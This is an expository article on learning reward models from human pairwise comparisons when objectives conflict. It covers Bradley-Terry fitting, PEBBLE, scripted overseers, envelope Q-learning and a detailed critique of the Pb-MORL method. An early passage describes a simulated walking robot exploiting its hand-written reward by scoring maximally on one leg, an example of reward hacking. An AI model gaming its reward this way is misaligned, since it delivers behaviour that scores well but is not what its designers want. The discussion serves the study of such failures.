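# Learning reward models from human pairwise comparisons across multiple objectives

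## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and conflicting objectives

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a driving program, without a handwritten formula for good behaviour. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A model learns from many such choices how to score behaviour, and the agent is trained to increase that score. The method gets harder when objectives conflict. A car that drives faster takes more risks, so which clip is better depends on how much weight the person gives to speed and to safety. Two careful people can therefore choose different clips without either making a mistake.

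Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action $a$. Its policy maps states to actions or to probabilities over actions. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. The sum of these numbers over a run, usually discounted so that later steps count less, is the return. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is called the policy's value. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from a run, and a trajectory segment is a short piece of it, often a second or two of video.

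### Why learn the reward at all

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write $r$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Sometimes engineers have had to add sensors just to measure the outcome, such as accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

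In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot from a standard benchmark, on the benchmark's hand-written reward. It reached the maximum score while walking on one leg, a failure usually called reward exploitation or reward hacking. With 200 comparisons answered by a human overseer, the same robot learned to walk on both legs.

Instead of comparing clips, people can demonstrate the task or score each clip out of ten. But they can't demonstrate it for a robot with dozens of joints and a body nothing like a human one. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological experiments in which people made relative judgements more easily and consistently than absolute ones, partly because a person has to hold an absolute scale in working memory, where it drifts. Christiano and colleagues also found that their human raters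 could give comparisons consistently more easily than scores. On simulated robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting a segment's true total reward, probably because the size of rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

### From answers to a reward model

One pair of segments with one question about it is a query, and it costs one label. The reward model $\hat r$ is usually a neural network that gives a score to a state and action. To fit it, one needs a rule connecting scores to answers, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons:

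$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)}$$

The left side is the chance that the overseer prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$. It is the logistic function of the difference between the two totals. If the totals are 3 and 2, the chance is 0.73; if they are 6 and 2, it is 0.98. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts who wins in the same way.

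Fitting then means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)} \big[\, y(0)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y(1)\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) \,\big]$$

The label $y$ is $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ for a clear choice and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. Suppose the model gives $\sigma^1$ a 0.73 chance of winning. The loss from that query is 0.31 if the overseer picks $\sigma^1$ and 1.31 if the overseer picks $\sigma^0$. In the second case, the next training step pulls the two totals towards each other. The overseer doesn't label individual time steps, so the model has to divide the credit among them in a way that makes the totals fit the overseer's choices over many comparisons.

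Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves the difference between the segments unchanged. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The formula implies that the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward between two segments grows. But people sometimes press the wrong button on an obvious pair, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random.

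Their interface let people choose one of two clips, call them equal, or decline to compare them, and it left declined pairs out of the data. Leaving them out is reasonable when there is one objective and people decline because a clip is confusing, but more doubtful when they decline because one clip is faster and the other safer.

### The training loop

The clips come from the agent's own behavior during training. The agent acts under its current policy, and the overseer compares some of the resulting clips. The reward model is then refitted to all the comparisons so far, the agent trains on the new rewards, and the cycle repeats.

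Earlier researchers had learned from comparisons on small problems, often with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues made this work with deep neural networks. They hired contractors and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human labels came close to the results of training on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels, the agent learned well on some but never beat the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 queries and less than an hour of their own time.

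Collecting labels throughout training matters because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start instead, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

Four years later, *PEBBLE* reduced the amount of human feedback and agent experience the loop needed. First, Lee and colleagues had the agent explore before the first query, using a temporary reward for reaching states far from those it had already visited. An untrained agent moves at random, and a person can learn little from comparing two clips of random movement. Second, *PEBBLE* keeps all past experience and recalculates the reward of every stored step after each refit of the reward model, a process called relabelling. Without this, each refit would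 make the stored rewards wrong. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with that problem by using learning algorithms that rely on fresh experience, which need a great deal of it.

In *PEBBLE*, the agent first explores, then trains. At regular intervals during training, it queries for labels, refits the reward model and relabels its past experience, until the label budget runs out. With 1,400 labels on simulated running and walking tasks, *PEBBLE* performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A modernised version of the 2017 method, given at least as many labels, performed worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

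### Overseers made of code

Those last results came from a scripted overseer, a program that answers the queries in place of a person. Researchers use one because comparing methods fairly takes many runs of each on many tasks, and answering 1,400 queries for every run would be too much work for people. The program has access to a true reward function that the agent never sees. In its simplest form, it adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. It answers instantly, and the same hidden function gives an exact measure of how well the agent did at the end.

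A perfect overseer is not much like a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of flawed ones:

- one chooses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula;
- one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time;
- one gives more weight to the end of the clip;
- one calls near-equal pairs a tie;
- one skips pairs in which neither segment shows enough of the wanted behaviour.

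Both tested methods often did badly when labels could be wrong, while ties and skips did little harm and even helped on a hard task. Under the skip rule, a program skips a comparison when both clips are poor. The rule cannot represent a person who finds both clips good in different ways, because the program has only a single hidden reward. How well any of these programs represents real people is a separate question.

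### Several objectives at once

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe how engineers usually handle conflicting aims. For a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, an engineer might set a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power and a smaller penalty for unmet irrigation demand, then train, check the result, adjust the numbers and repeat. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer has to guess at the numbers, since doubling the reward for power need not double the power produced, and stops at the first acceptable policy without knowing what else was possible. They add that this method leaves the engineer to settle a trade-off that a government should decide, and makes decisions hard to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, it helps to learn that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into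 the dog by half a percentage point, but not that it would have reduced the value by 3.451 units.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) identifies three situations in which combining the objectives into a single reward is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. As Hayes and colleagues describe them, the trade-off may become known only after training, the user may be unable to express it as a formula, or the formula may be known but lead to an intractable single-objective problem.

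The alternative is to keep the objectives separate. The reward $\mathbf r(s,a)$ and the value of a policy $\mathbf V^\pi$ then both become vectors with one number per objective. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) lists three things the objectives can represent: different criteria for one decision-maker, risks or chances of success, and the payoffs of different parties, in which case conflicts between objectives are conflicts between people.

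A weight vector $\mathbf w$ assigns each objective a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one. Scalarisation reduces the reward vector $\mathbf r$ to a single number, most often the weighted sum $\mathbf w^\top \mathbf r$. Suppose clip A totals 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and clip B totals 1 and 2. For an overseer who weights the objectives equally, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.62 that the overseer picks A. For a second overseer who puts 0.8 of the weight on safety, the scores are 1.4 and 1.8, and the probability of picking A drops to 0.40. An ordinary reward model trained on both overseers' answers, with no record of the weights, can only treat their disagreement as noise.

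### What a weighted sum misses

Even without weights, some policies are worse than others. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so improving any of them on one objective makes it worse on another.

Trying every weight vector can miss policies on the front. Suppose a fast policy has values (4, 0) for speed and safety, a safe one has (0, 4), and a compromise has (1.5, 1.5). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If $w$ is the weight on speed, the fast policy scores $4w$, the safe one scores $4(1-w)$, and the compromise always scores 1.5. The better of the first two scores at least 2, even at $w = 0.5$, where they tie. No weighting therefore selects the compromise, although many people would choose it. The policies that some weighting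 selects make up the convex hull, and a subset with at least one best policy for every weighting is a convex coverage set.

Whether this is a serious loss depends on whether the user cares about averages or single runs. If a coin toss before each run chooses between the fast and the safe policy, the average is (2, 2), which dominates the compromise. More generally, Hayes and colleagues report that if random mixing is allowed, a convex coverage set is enough to build a best policy for any user who wants more of each objective and judges long-run averages. But each single run still comes out at (4, 0) or (0, 4), and an average over other patients doesn't help a patient who gets one course of treatment. If a user judges each run by its worse objective, the coin toss scores 0 every time, while a compromise that reliably delivers (1.5, 1.5) scores 1.5.

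Most methods that combine comparisons with several objectives still use weighted sums because, unlike most non-linear formulas, they can be added up step by step, as ordinary reinforcement learning requires.

### One policy for every weighting

Training a separate policy for each weight vector soon takes a lot of compute. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained one network that takes the weights as an input alongside the state. They call the weights "preferences", a word that elsewhere in this field usually means the answers to comparisons. A user who wants safer behaviour can then change the weights without retraining the network.

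Envelope Q-learning extends standard Q-learning, which learns a Q-function that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. In the envelope version, the estimate $\mathbf Q(s,a,\mathbf w)$ is a vector with one number per objective. When updating the estimate for a weighting, older methods looked ahead to the next state and chose the best action using only the estimates for that same weighting. The envelope update also uses estimates for other weightings. Suppose the network's best plan so far for equal weights is worth (1.5, 1.5), but training with speed-heavy weights has produced a plan worth (4, 0). Under equal weights that plan scores 2 rather than 1.5, so the update adopts it immediately, without having to rediscover it.

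Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the exact form of this update converges to values as good as the best achievable under every weighting. In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, their agent averaged a weighted score of 321 over randomly drawn weights, compared with 163 for the older kind of update, though results varied a good deal between runs. The guarantee covers only weighted sums, so it does not extend to the compromise policy above.

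### Two ways to keep score

Evaluating a method that produces many policies, or one adjustable policy, requires a measure of the whole collection. The two usual measures are expected utility and hypervolume, which can rank methods differently.

Expected utility asks how well a user with randomly drawn weights would do, if that user picked the best policy in the set $S$:

$$\mathrm{EU}(S) = \mathbb E_{\mathbf w}\Big[\max_{\pi \in S} \mathbf w^\top \mathbf V^\pi\Big]$$

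To evaluate a single policy that takes weights as input, one feeds it each sampled weight vector and averages the weighted returns. Hypervolume doesn't use weights. It measures the size of the region between the values the set of policies achieves and a fixed reference point, usually a guess at the worst possible result. With two objectives, this size is an area.

Adding the compromise policy to the fast and safe policies raises the hypervolume but not the expected utility. With weights drawn uniformly, the expected utility stays at 3 because the compromise is not the best policy under any weighting. The hypervolume rises from 9 to 11.25 when measured from a reference point of (−1, −1), and from 0 to 2.25 when measured from (0, 0). The added area is 2.25 in both cases, but it is a 25% increase in the first and the entire hypervolume in the second, so the relative size of the gain depends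 on the chosen reference point.

Hayes and colleagues prefer measures based on utility. They argue that hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything a user would recognise as value, and that one extreme policy nobody wants can raise it a great deal. But expected utility requires a sensible guess about which weights users will have. For methods that assume weighted sums from the start, expected utility is more informative, and a gain in hypervolume alone is weak evidence of improvement.

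### Four ways of putting the question

Everything so far takes either the reward vector or the weights as known. When both have to come from comparisons, the designer must decide what to ask. There are four main options:

- The overseer sees a pair together with a weight vector and chooses the better segment under that weighting, as in Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.
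- The overseer judges one objective at a time ("which clip is safer?"), or each person answers only for themselves, and each objective or person gets a separate reward model.
- The overseer says which segment is better overall, and the method infers the weighting behind the answers.
- The overseer may also answer that the two segments cannot be compared, and the method learns from that answer instead of discarding it.

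These options differ first in what the labels can determine. An overall choice reflects each objective's score multiplied by its weight, so doubling the speed scores and halving the weight on speed, with the other products unchanged, would produce the same answers. Stating the weights, or asking about safety alone, removes that ambiguity but requires more questions, and so more labels, per pair. It then matters how many labels each approach needs, when in training to ask for them and which pairs to show. It also matters whether people can answer the questions. They are used to judging which clip is safer, but may find it harder to judge which is better if safety has a weight of exactly 0.7. A scripted overseer doesn't have this difficulty because it computes the weighted sum directly.

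## Asking for a comparison under a stated weighting

In Mu and colleagues' preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning (Pb-MORL), the overseer sees two segments and a weight vector, and picks the segment that is better for someone with those priorities. The overseer may see the same pair again under different weights, and choosing the other segment then does not contradict the first answer.

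The main argument for this method is that stating the weights removes disagreements that an ordinary reward model has to treat as noise. A fast driver and a cautious one may prefer different clips, but they can agree on which is better for somebody who cares mostly about speed. An overseer can also answer for people with other priorities, so one overseer can cover the whole range of future users, who then set the weights themselves. Mu and colleagues give the example of an energy storage system whose operator puts more weight on cost when electricity is expensive, and more on the system's lifespan when it is under strain.

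The main advantage of stating a weighting is that it supplies exactly the information that comparisons alone cannot reveal. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) accept this in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, although they object to this type of question and prefer a different one.

### The label and the likelihood

Every record in the training data has four parts, $(\sigma^0, \sigma^1, \mathbf w, y)$: two segments, the weights and the overseer's answer. The label $y$ works as in the single-objective case, except that Pb-MORL uses the code for a tie, $(0.5,0.5)$, when the overseer can't decide as well. The reward model $\hat{\mathbf r}(s,a)$ gives one score per objective, and the weights combine these scores into a single total for each segment:

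$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0 \mid \mathbf w) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf w^\top \hat{\mathbf r}(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf w^\top \hat{\mathbf r}(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf w^\top \hat{\mathbf r}(s^0_t,a^0_t)}$$

Apart from the weights, the only new element is the discount factor $\gamma$. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, so the seventh step of a segment counts 94% as much as the first. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but each probability is computed using the weights stored in its record.

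The paper's table of notation codes a win for $\sigma^0$ as 0, but its definition of the scripted overseer codes it as 1. Anyone implementing this from the paper should check the label coding, because mixing the two would train the model to prefer the worse segment.

The weights enter the likelihood but not the network, whose only inputs are a state and an action. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the same likelihood in a method with several overseers, and point out that this arrangement makes it possible to recover separate scores from single choices. If the network also took the weights as an input, it could fit each weighting with an unrelated set of scores, and the same clip could get a different safety score under each one.

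### What the labels determine

In the earlier example, clip A is ahead of clip B by 2 on speed and behind by 1 on safety, so the difference is $\mathbf d = (2,-1)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's) equal the weighted difference $\mathbf w^\top \mathbf d$.

- With weights (0.8, 0.2) on speed and safety, the log-odds are $1.6 - 0.2 = 1.4$, and the overseer picks A with probability 0.80.
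- With weights (0.2, 0.8), they are $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$, and the probability is 0.40.

If $w$ is the weight on speed, the log-odds are $2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$. The favoured clip therefore changes from B to A at $w = 1/3$.

Now run the calculation backwards. Suppose we know only the two log-odds and want the difference $(d_1, d_2)$:

$$0.8\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2 = 1.4, \qquad 0.2\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2 = -0.4$$

Multiplying the first equation by four and subtracting the second gives $3d_1 = 6$, so $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = -1$. We can therefore work out how much faster and how much less safe A is from the answers under two weightings, without asking about speed or safety separately.

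With $m$ objectives, let the rows of a matrix $\mathbf W$ be $m$ weight vectors, and let $\boldsymbol\ell$ be the vector of corresponding log-odds. Then $\mathbf W \mathbf d = \boldsymbol\ell$, which has exactly one solution for $\mathbf d$ if the weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Recovering $\mathbf d$ therefore takes as many independent weightings as there are objectives. Weightings drawn at random from the whole range are almost certain to be independent.

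Comparisons under a single weighting are not enough to determine the separate components. Under (0.8, 0.2), the differences (2, −1) and (1.5, 1) both give log-odds of 1.4, yet A is the more dangerous clip in the first case and the safer clip in the second. Adikari and colleagues note that a label constrains only one linear combination of the components, so repeating the same weighting leaves other combinations unconstrained.

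The stated weights also fix the scale of each objective relative to the others. If the model doubled its speed scores, the difference would become (4, −1), and the speed weight at which its preference switches from B to A would fall from 1/3 to 1/5. At a speed weight of 0.25, the model would then favour A, contradicting the overseer's label for B.

Log-odds are estimated from frequencies, and each answer is a single choice, so the model has to pool answers to many similar pairs. An overseer who never errs provides no such frequencies, because they always pick A when the speed weight exceeds 1/3. From these answers, the model can learn where the choice switches, and hence the ratio of 2 to −1, but not the overall size of the difference. The size doesn't matter, because multiplying every objective by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies.

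The undetermined zero point of the reward causes more trouble, and each objective now has its own. If runs can end early, an extra reward for each step may teach the agent to prolong them.

The weightings also have to differ substantially. Suppose sampling error raises the first log-odds by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. With the weightings above, the solution becomes (2.17, −1.17), which is close to the true values. With weightings of (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), the same errors give (4.5, −3.5). Adikari and colleagues deliberately draw weightings close to each overseer's own, and acknowledge that this identifies the components only locally. That is enough for them because they use each learned reward only at that overseer's own weighting. Pb-MORL is meant to produce a policy for any weighting, so it needs weightings from the whole range.

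### One label at a time

The model doesn't solve equations. It makes a small correction after each batch of labels. If $\hat{\mathbf d}$ is the model's current estimate of the difference between A and B, $P$ is its predicted chance of A, and $c$ is 1 if the overseer picks A and 0 otherwise, then a gradient step of size $\eta$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf d} \leftarrow \hat{\mathbf d} + \eta\,(c - P)\,\mathbf w$$

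Suppose the model initially estimates no difference between the clips, so $\hat{\mathbf d} = (0,0)$ and $P = 0.5$, and let $\eta = 1$. The overseer picks A under the weighting (0.8, 0.2), which moves the estimate to (0.4, 0.1). Most of the change is in speed because speed had most of the weight. The model now also wrongly rates A as slightly safer.

Next the overseer picks B under (0.2, 0.8). The model had given A a 54% chance of being picked, so the correction is $-0.54 \times (0.2, 0.8)$, and the estimate becomes (0.29, −0.33). Both signs are right after two labels. In practice the step changes a network's parameters, so it also changes the scores of similar states in clips the overseer has never seen.

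### The algorithm, step by step

Pb-MORL places this fitting inside the usual loop of acting, asking and training:

1. **Act.** For an initial period the agent takes random actions. After that it follows its current policy, which takes a weight vector as an input alongside the state.
2. **Store.** The reward model scores each step, and the agent saves the state, the action, the next state, the vector of scores and the weights in a buffer of past experience.
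3. **Sample.** Every 500 iterations a session begins. The program draws 300 pairs of segments from the buffer, and separately draws ten weight vectors.
4. **Ask.** The overseer judges every pair under every weight vector, which comes to 3,000 labels per session.
5. **Fit.** The program draws small batches from all the labels so far and updates the reward model on the loss above.
6. **Relabel.** It recalculates the reward vector of every stored step with the updated model, as *PEBBLE* does for a single reward.
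7. **Train.** It updates the agent's value estimates by envelope Q-learning on the relabelled experience, and adjusts the policy to choose actions with a higher weighted value. Then the agent acts again.

The weights have two roles. The agent can train under any weighting without asking anyone for labels, because the reward model already outputs a full reward vector. Only the weights in step 4 require new labels.

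Asking about every pair under every weighting is simple and tends to narrow down the weighting at which the preference for each pair switches, but many of the questions are redundant. If clip A is both faster and safer than clip B, the answer is the same under all ten weightings. With two objectives and an overseer who never errs, if A is the faster clip and wins at a speed weight of 0.4, it must also win at 0.8.

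Mu and colleagues chose envelope Q-learning for its convergence guarantee, but any multi-objective learner that accepts a reward vector could replace it. They also managed the buffer so that the reward model stayed accurate for behaviour close to the current policy, which matters when comparing results.

### What the theorems establish

The four theorems assume an ideal overseer who can compare any two segments, of any length, under any weighting. The answers don't depend on the order of the pair or on when the segments occur. They are also transitive, so an overseer who prefers A to B and B to C under some weighting also prefers A to C under it. The answers reflect a true reward vector, whose weighted value at any step never exceeds a bound $r_{\max}$. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may fail in practice.

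Theorems 1 and 2 concern an idealised procedure rather than the algorithm above. Take a grid of weightings. Under each one, compare every possible policy with every other by means of segments, and keep the policies that no other policy beats. By Theorem 1, every policy kept in this way lies on the Pareto front, provided the segments are long enough. (Strictly, the weights must all be positive. Under (1, 0), policies worth (4, 0) and (4, 1) tie, so the procedure would keep both even though (4, 1) dominates.)

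Segment length matters because the overseer judges a piece of a run and the theorem is about the whole of it. After $H$ steps, the discounted reward still to come is at most $\gamma^H r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If two segments differ by more than twice this amount, nothing that happens later can reverse the result. When every pair differs by at least $\delta$, a length of

$$H \ge \log_\gamma \frac{\delta(1-\gamma)}{2\,r_{\max}}$$

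is enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = r_{\max} = 1$, that comes to 528 steps. The experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps. The bound is needlessly strict for tasks with short runs, but the energy task has runs of up to 50 steps and segments of only 10, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

By Theorem 2, the same procedure finds the entire front if the front is convex. The proof replaces the infinitely many weightings with a finite grid by assuming that the best policy for any weighting is also best for all weightings close to it. Taken literally, this assumption is false whenever there is a trade-off to learn, because the best policy must then change at some weighting. For example, if a fast policy is worth (4, 0) and a safe one is worth (0, 4), the best policy changes where speed has half the weight, and neither policy is best on both sides of that point. The proof is easy to fix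 because it only needs the grid to contain, for each policy, a weighting under which that policy is best. A fine enough grid does so when there are finitely many policies and each is best over a range of some width.

Theorem 3 applies to fronts of any shape, including the one containing the compromise policy with values (1.5, 1.5), which no weighted sum selects. It uses only the unit weightings, which are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two objectives. The fast policy beats the compromise under (1, 0) but loses to it under (0, 1), so neither dominates and both stay. A policy with values (1, 1) loses to the compromise under both weightings and drops out. This works for non-convex fronts because each answer gives the order of two policies on a single objective, and Pareto dominance depends only on those orders.

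The proof of Theorem 3 compares the policies in a given list, but Pb-MORL as implemented trains one network by envelope Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues designed to recover only the convex coverage set. It would therefore still miss the compromise. The learned reward vector doesn't cause this problem, and a learner built for non-linear trade-offs could start from the same vector. As with other methods built on weighted sums, the problem affects users who need a deterministic policy or who care about single runs.

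By Theorem 4, if the learned reward ranks all segments under every weighting exactly as the overseer does, then maximising it yields the overseer's best policy. This is nearly true by definition. The theorem does not give the number of labels needed to reach such agreement, or limit the harm from a reward model that is slightly wrong. The proof also moves from ranking segments to ranking policies without accounting for randomness. In a random environment, a policy produces many different runs, so one better run does not show that the policy is better on average. Together, the theorems show that answers under stated weightings contain enough information in principle, but experiments are needed to show whether the algorithm can extract it from a finite number of labels.

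### Five simulated tasks

Mu and colleagues used a scripted overseer that always prefers the option with the higher weighted sum of the true rewards. They compared their agent with one they call the oracle, which was trained with envelope Q-learning directly on the true reward vector. They ran each comparison with five random seeds and scored both agents on expected utility and hypervolume.

Three of the tasks are small standard benchmarks. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine on a 10 by 11 grid looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures lie further away. In Fruit Tree, the agent makes six left-or-right choices and reaches a leaf with set amounts of six nutrients. In Resource Gathering, the agent collects gold or a gem on a 5 by 5 grid and returns home, with a 10% risk of death whenever it meets one of two enemies. The other two tasks are closer to engineering problems. An energy store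 must meet demand as prices and renewable supply change, and a car must drive along a three-lane highway among simulated traffic.

| Task | Objectives | Segment length (steps) | Pb-MORL compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | treasure value, time | 7 | about equal expected utility |
| Fruit Tree | six nutrients | 6 | equal expected utility, higher hypervolume |
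| Resource Gathering | survival, gold, gem | 10 | expected utility close to the best, weaker hypervolume |
| Energy storage | electricity cost, number of discharges | 10 | higher expected utility, equal hypervolume |
| Highway driving | speed, right-hand lane, no collisions | 3 and 6 | higher on both |

The results are encouraging, especially on Fruit Tree, where the model had to separate six objectives using only choices between weighted totals. But Fruit Tree is small. Six binary choices lead to 64 leaves, or 2,016 possible pairs, and the overseer compares 300 pairs in a single session. Each Fruit Tree segment also covers a complete run, so the overseer never has to judge a run from only part of it. The paper presents its results as training curves, without a table of final scores, so it is hard to say how large any of the differences are.

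Resource Gathering is the one clear weakness. Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned model is imprecise in rare cases because returns in this task are only 0 or ±1. This is plausible because when neither segment includes a death or a successful return home, both score zero and the label is a tie, so the model can learn from many queries only that neither event occurred.

The sampling of weights may add to the problem. If the ten weight vectors are drawn uniformly over three objectives, each has only a 3% chance of giving a single objective more than 0.9 of the weight. Policies that specialise in gold, the gem or survival are at the edges of the front, where they can contribute a good deal of hypervolume but affect few of the randomly drawn users. A reward model that was wrong mainly at these edges would produce the reported pattern of good expected utility and poor hypervolume.

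### When the learned reward beat the true one

On the energy and highway tasks, the agent that learned from comparisons did better than the reference agent, which had the true reward. The scripted overseer computed every answer from that same reward, so its labels can't contain any information about the task that the reference agent lacked. The true reward also determines expected utility, so no policy can beat one that is optimal under each weighting. The reference agent must therefore not have found the best policies.

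In the highway task, the reference agent improved, then got much worse, and recovered slowly. Mu and colleagues suggest that it first learned to drive aggressively for speed and had to explore again once collisions greatly reduced its reward. They think comparisons keep the agent from focusing too much on one objective because they emphasise the relative merits of behaviours, such as safe overtaking being better than aggressive overtaking. For the energy task, they argue that the true reward is hard to optimise directly because the dynamics are random and complicated, and that preferences offer more flexible guidance.

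This account is doubtful because the scripted overseer ranks overtaking manoeuvres only by the weighted true reward. If its labels favour safe overtaking over aggressive overtaking, the true reward does too. A more likely explanation is that the learned reward is easier to train on. The true reward penalises a collision only at the step when it happens. The reward model learns only from totals over several steps, so it may assign part of the penalty to the steps before a crash, such as closing in on the car ahead, which gives the agent an earlier signal to avoid it. Christiano and colleagues offered a similar explanation when their agents slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward in simulated robot tasks.

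More mundane explanations are also possible. The scale of the learned scores may happen to suit the optimiser, and the way the buffer was managed may have helped. The highway agents trained for only 200,000 steps, perhaps too few for the reference agent to finish recovering. Training the reference agent for longer, or on a smoothed version of the true reward, would help separate these explanations.

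Until someone does so, the safest reading is that Pb-MORL lost little or nothing in these tasks by learning the reward. Its advantage over training on the true reward may not carry over to other tasks. On simulated robots with two conflicting overseers, Adikari and colleagues found that Pb-MORL did worse than an agent trained on the true rewards.

### What does a weight of 0.7 mean?

The most serious objection is that a weight has a definite meaning only relative to the units of the objective it multiplies. Suppose the speed totals in the example of clips A and B are in metres per second. Converting them to kilometres per hour increases A's lead on speed from 2 to 7.2. Under weights of (0.2, 0.8), this changes the log-odds from −0.4 to 0.64 and the favoured clip from B to A, even though the clips and weights are the same. But the person answering sees only the clips and the weights, and is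 never told the units.

The highway task shows how much the intuitive meaning can differ from the computed one. Its true reward gives between 0 and 1 per step for speed, 1 per step for being in the right-hand lane, and −1 for a collision. Suppose the car drives for six steps in each of two clips. In the first, it drives at top speed in the right-hand lane and crashes on the last step. In the second, it drives at medium speed in the middle lane and doesn't crash. Ignoring the slight discount, the totals for speed, lane and collision are (6, 6, −1) and (3, 0, 0).

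If avoiding collisions gets 0.7 of the weight and the other objectives split the rest equally, the crash clip scores 1.1 and the safe clip 0.45, so the scripted overseer picks the crash clip. It switches to the safe clip only when the weight on collisions passes 0.82. A person who reads that safety counts for 70% would almost certainly pick the safe clip.

Nobody has to tell the person the units, because the person's answers determine them. If a person consistently rejects the crash clip when safety has a weight of 0.7, a crash will count for much more in the fitted model than one step in the right-hand lane. The model will learn what the person means by safety, which is arguably better than what the engineer wrote down. Each consistent way of reading the weights corresponds to some reward vector, which can be recovered from the labels.

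The reply depends on overseers being consistent. One overseer who thinks of speed in metres per second switches from B to A at a speed weight of 0.33, and another who thinks in kilometres per hour switches at 0.12. Between those weights they give opposite answers, although they agree about both clips and see the same weights. Stating the weights was meant to prevent disagreement, but the overseers now disagree because they use different scales. One overseer can also give opposite answers in different sessions if their sense of the scale drifts. A user who later sets the safety weight to 0.7 gets what the overseers meant by 0.7, which may not be what the user means.

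Research on human decisions gives some reason to worry that overseers will misread the weights they are given. In decision analysis, the weight on an objective should depend on how much the options differ on it. If the flats on offer differ by £10 in rent and an hour in travel time, rent should get little weight, however much the tenant cares about money in general. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on whether people follow this rule. When participants stated importance weights directly, the weights did not respond to the range of outcomes. People seem to treat such a weight as the importance of a topic in general rather than as an exchange rate between quantities. This evidence is indirect, because the participants produced weights and Pb-MORL's overseer receives them, but people seem likely to read a weight in much the same way.

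Researchers who work with known rewards have had the same problem. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that weights are hard to choose when objectives have different units or scales. It replaces them with a limit on how strongly each objective may influence the policy, so changing the units makes no difference. But these limits control how an agent trains, and would not help a person decide which of two clips is better.

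Normalising the objectives looks more promising. *MORAL* (2022), which learns objectives from demonstrations and then infers their weights from comparisons, divides each objective's reward by the size of the return that a policy trained on that objective achieves. This is meant to stop a single answer from ruling out too many candidate weightings, but it also gives one unit of reward a similar meaning for every objective. Pb-MORL can't simply copy this step, because it would need the achievable return on each objective before the first query, when it hasn't yet learned their reward functions.

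A designer could instead show the overseer the slowest and fastest clips, and the safest and most dangerous ones, and explain that each weight refers to the whole distance between the two extremes. This would give every overseer the same units and fit the rule from decision analysis. These clips would have to stay fixed as the agent improved, or the meaning of the old labels would change.

Even with agreed units, the question is still hard to answer. Drago and colleagues object that, to apply a specific numerical weighting, a person must put a number on how fast and how safe each clip is before balancing the two. Researchers originally asked people to compare clips partly to spare them that kind of scoring. The Pb-MORL experiments don't show how well people would manage it, because no person answered the queries.

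## Asking about one objective, or one person, at a time

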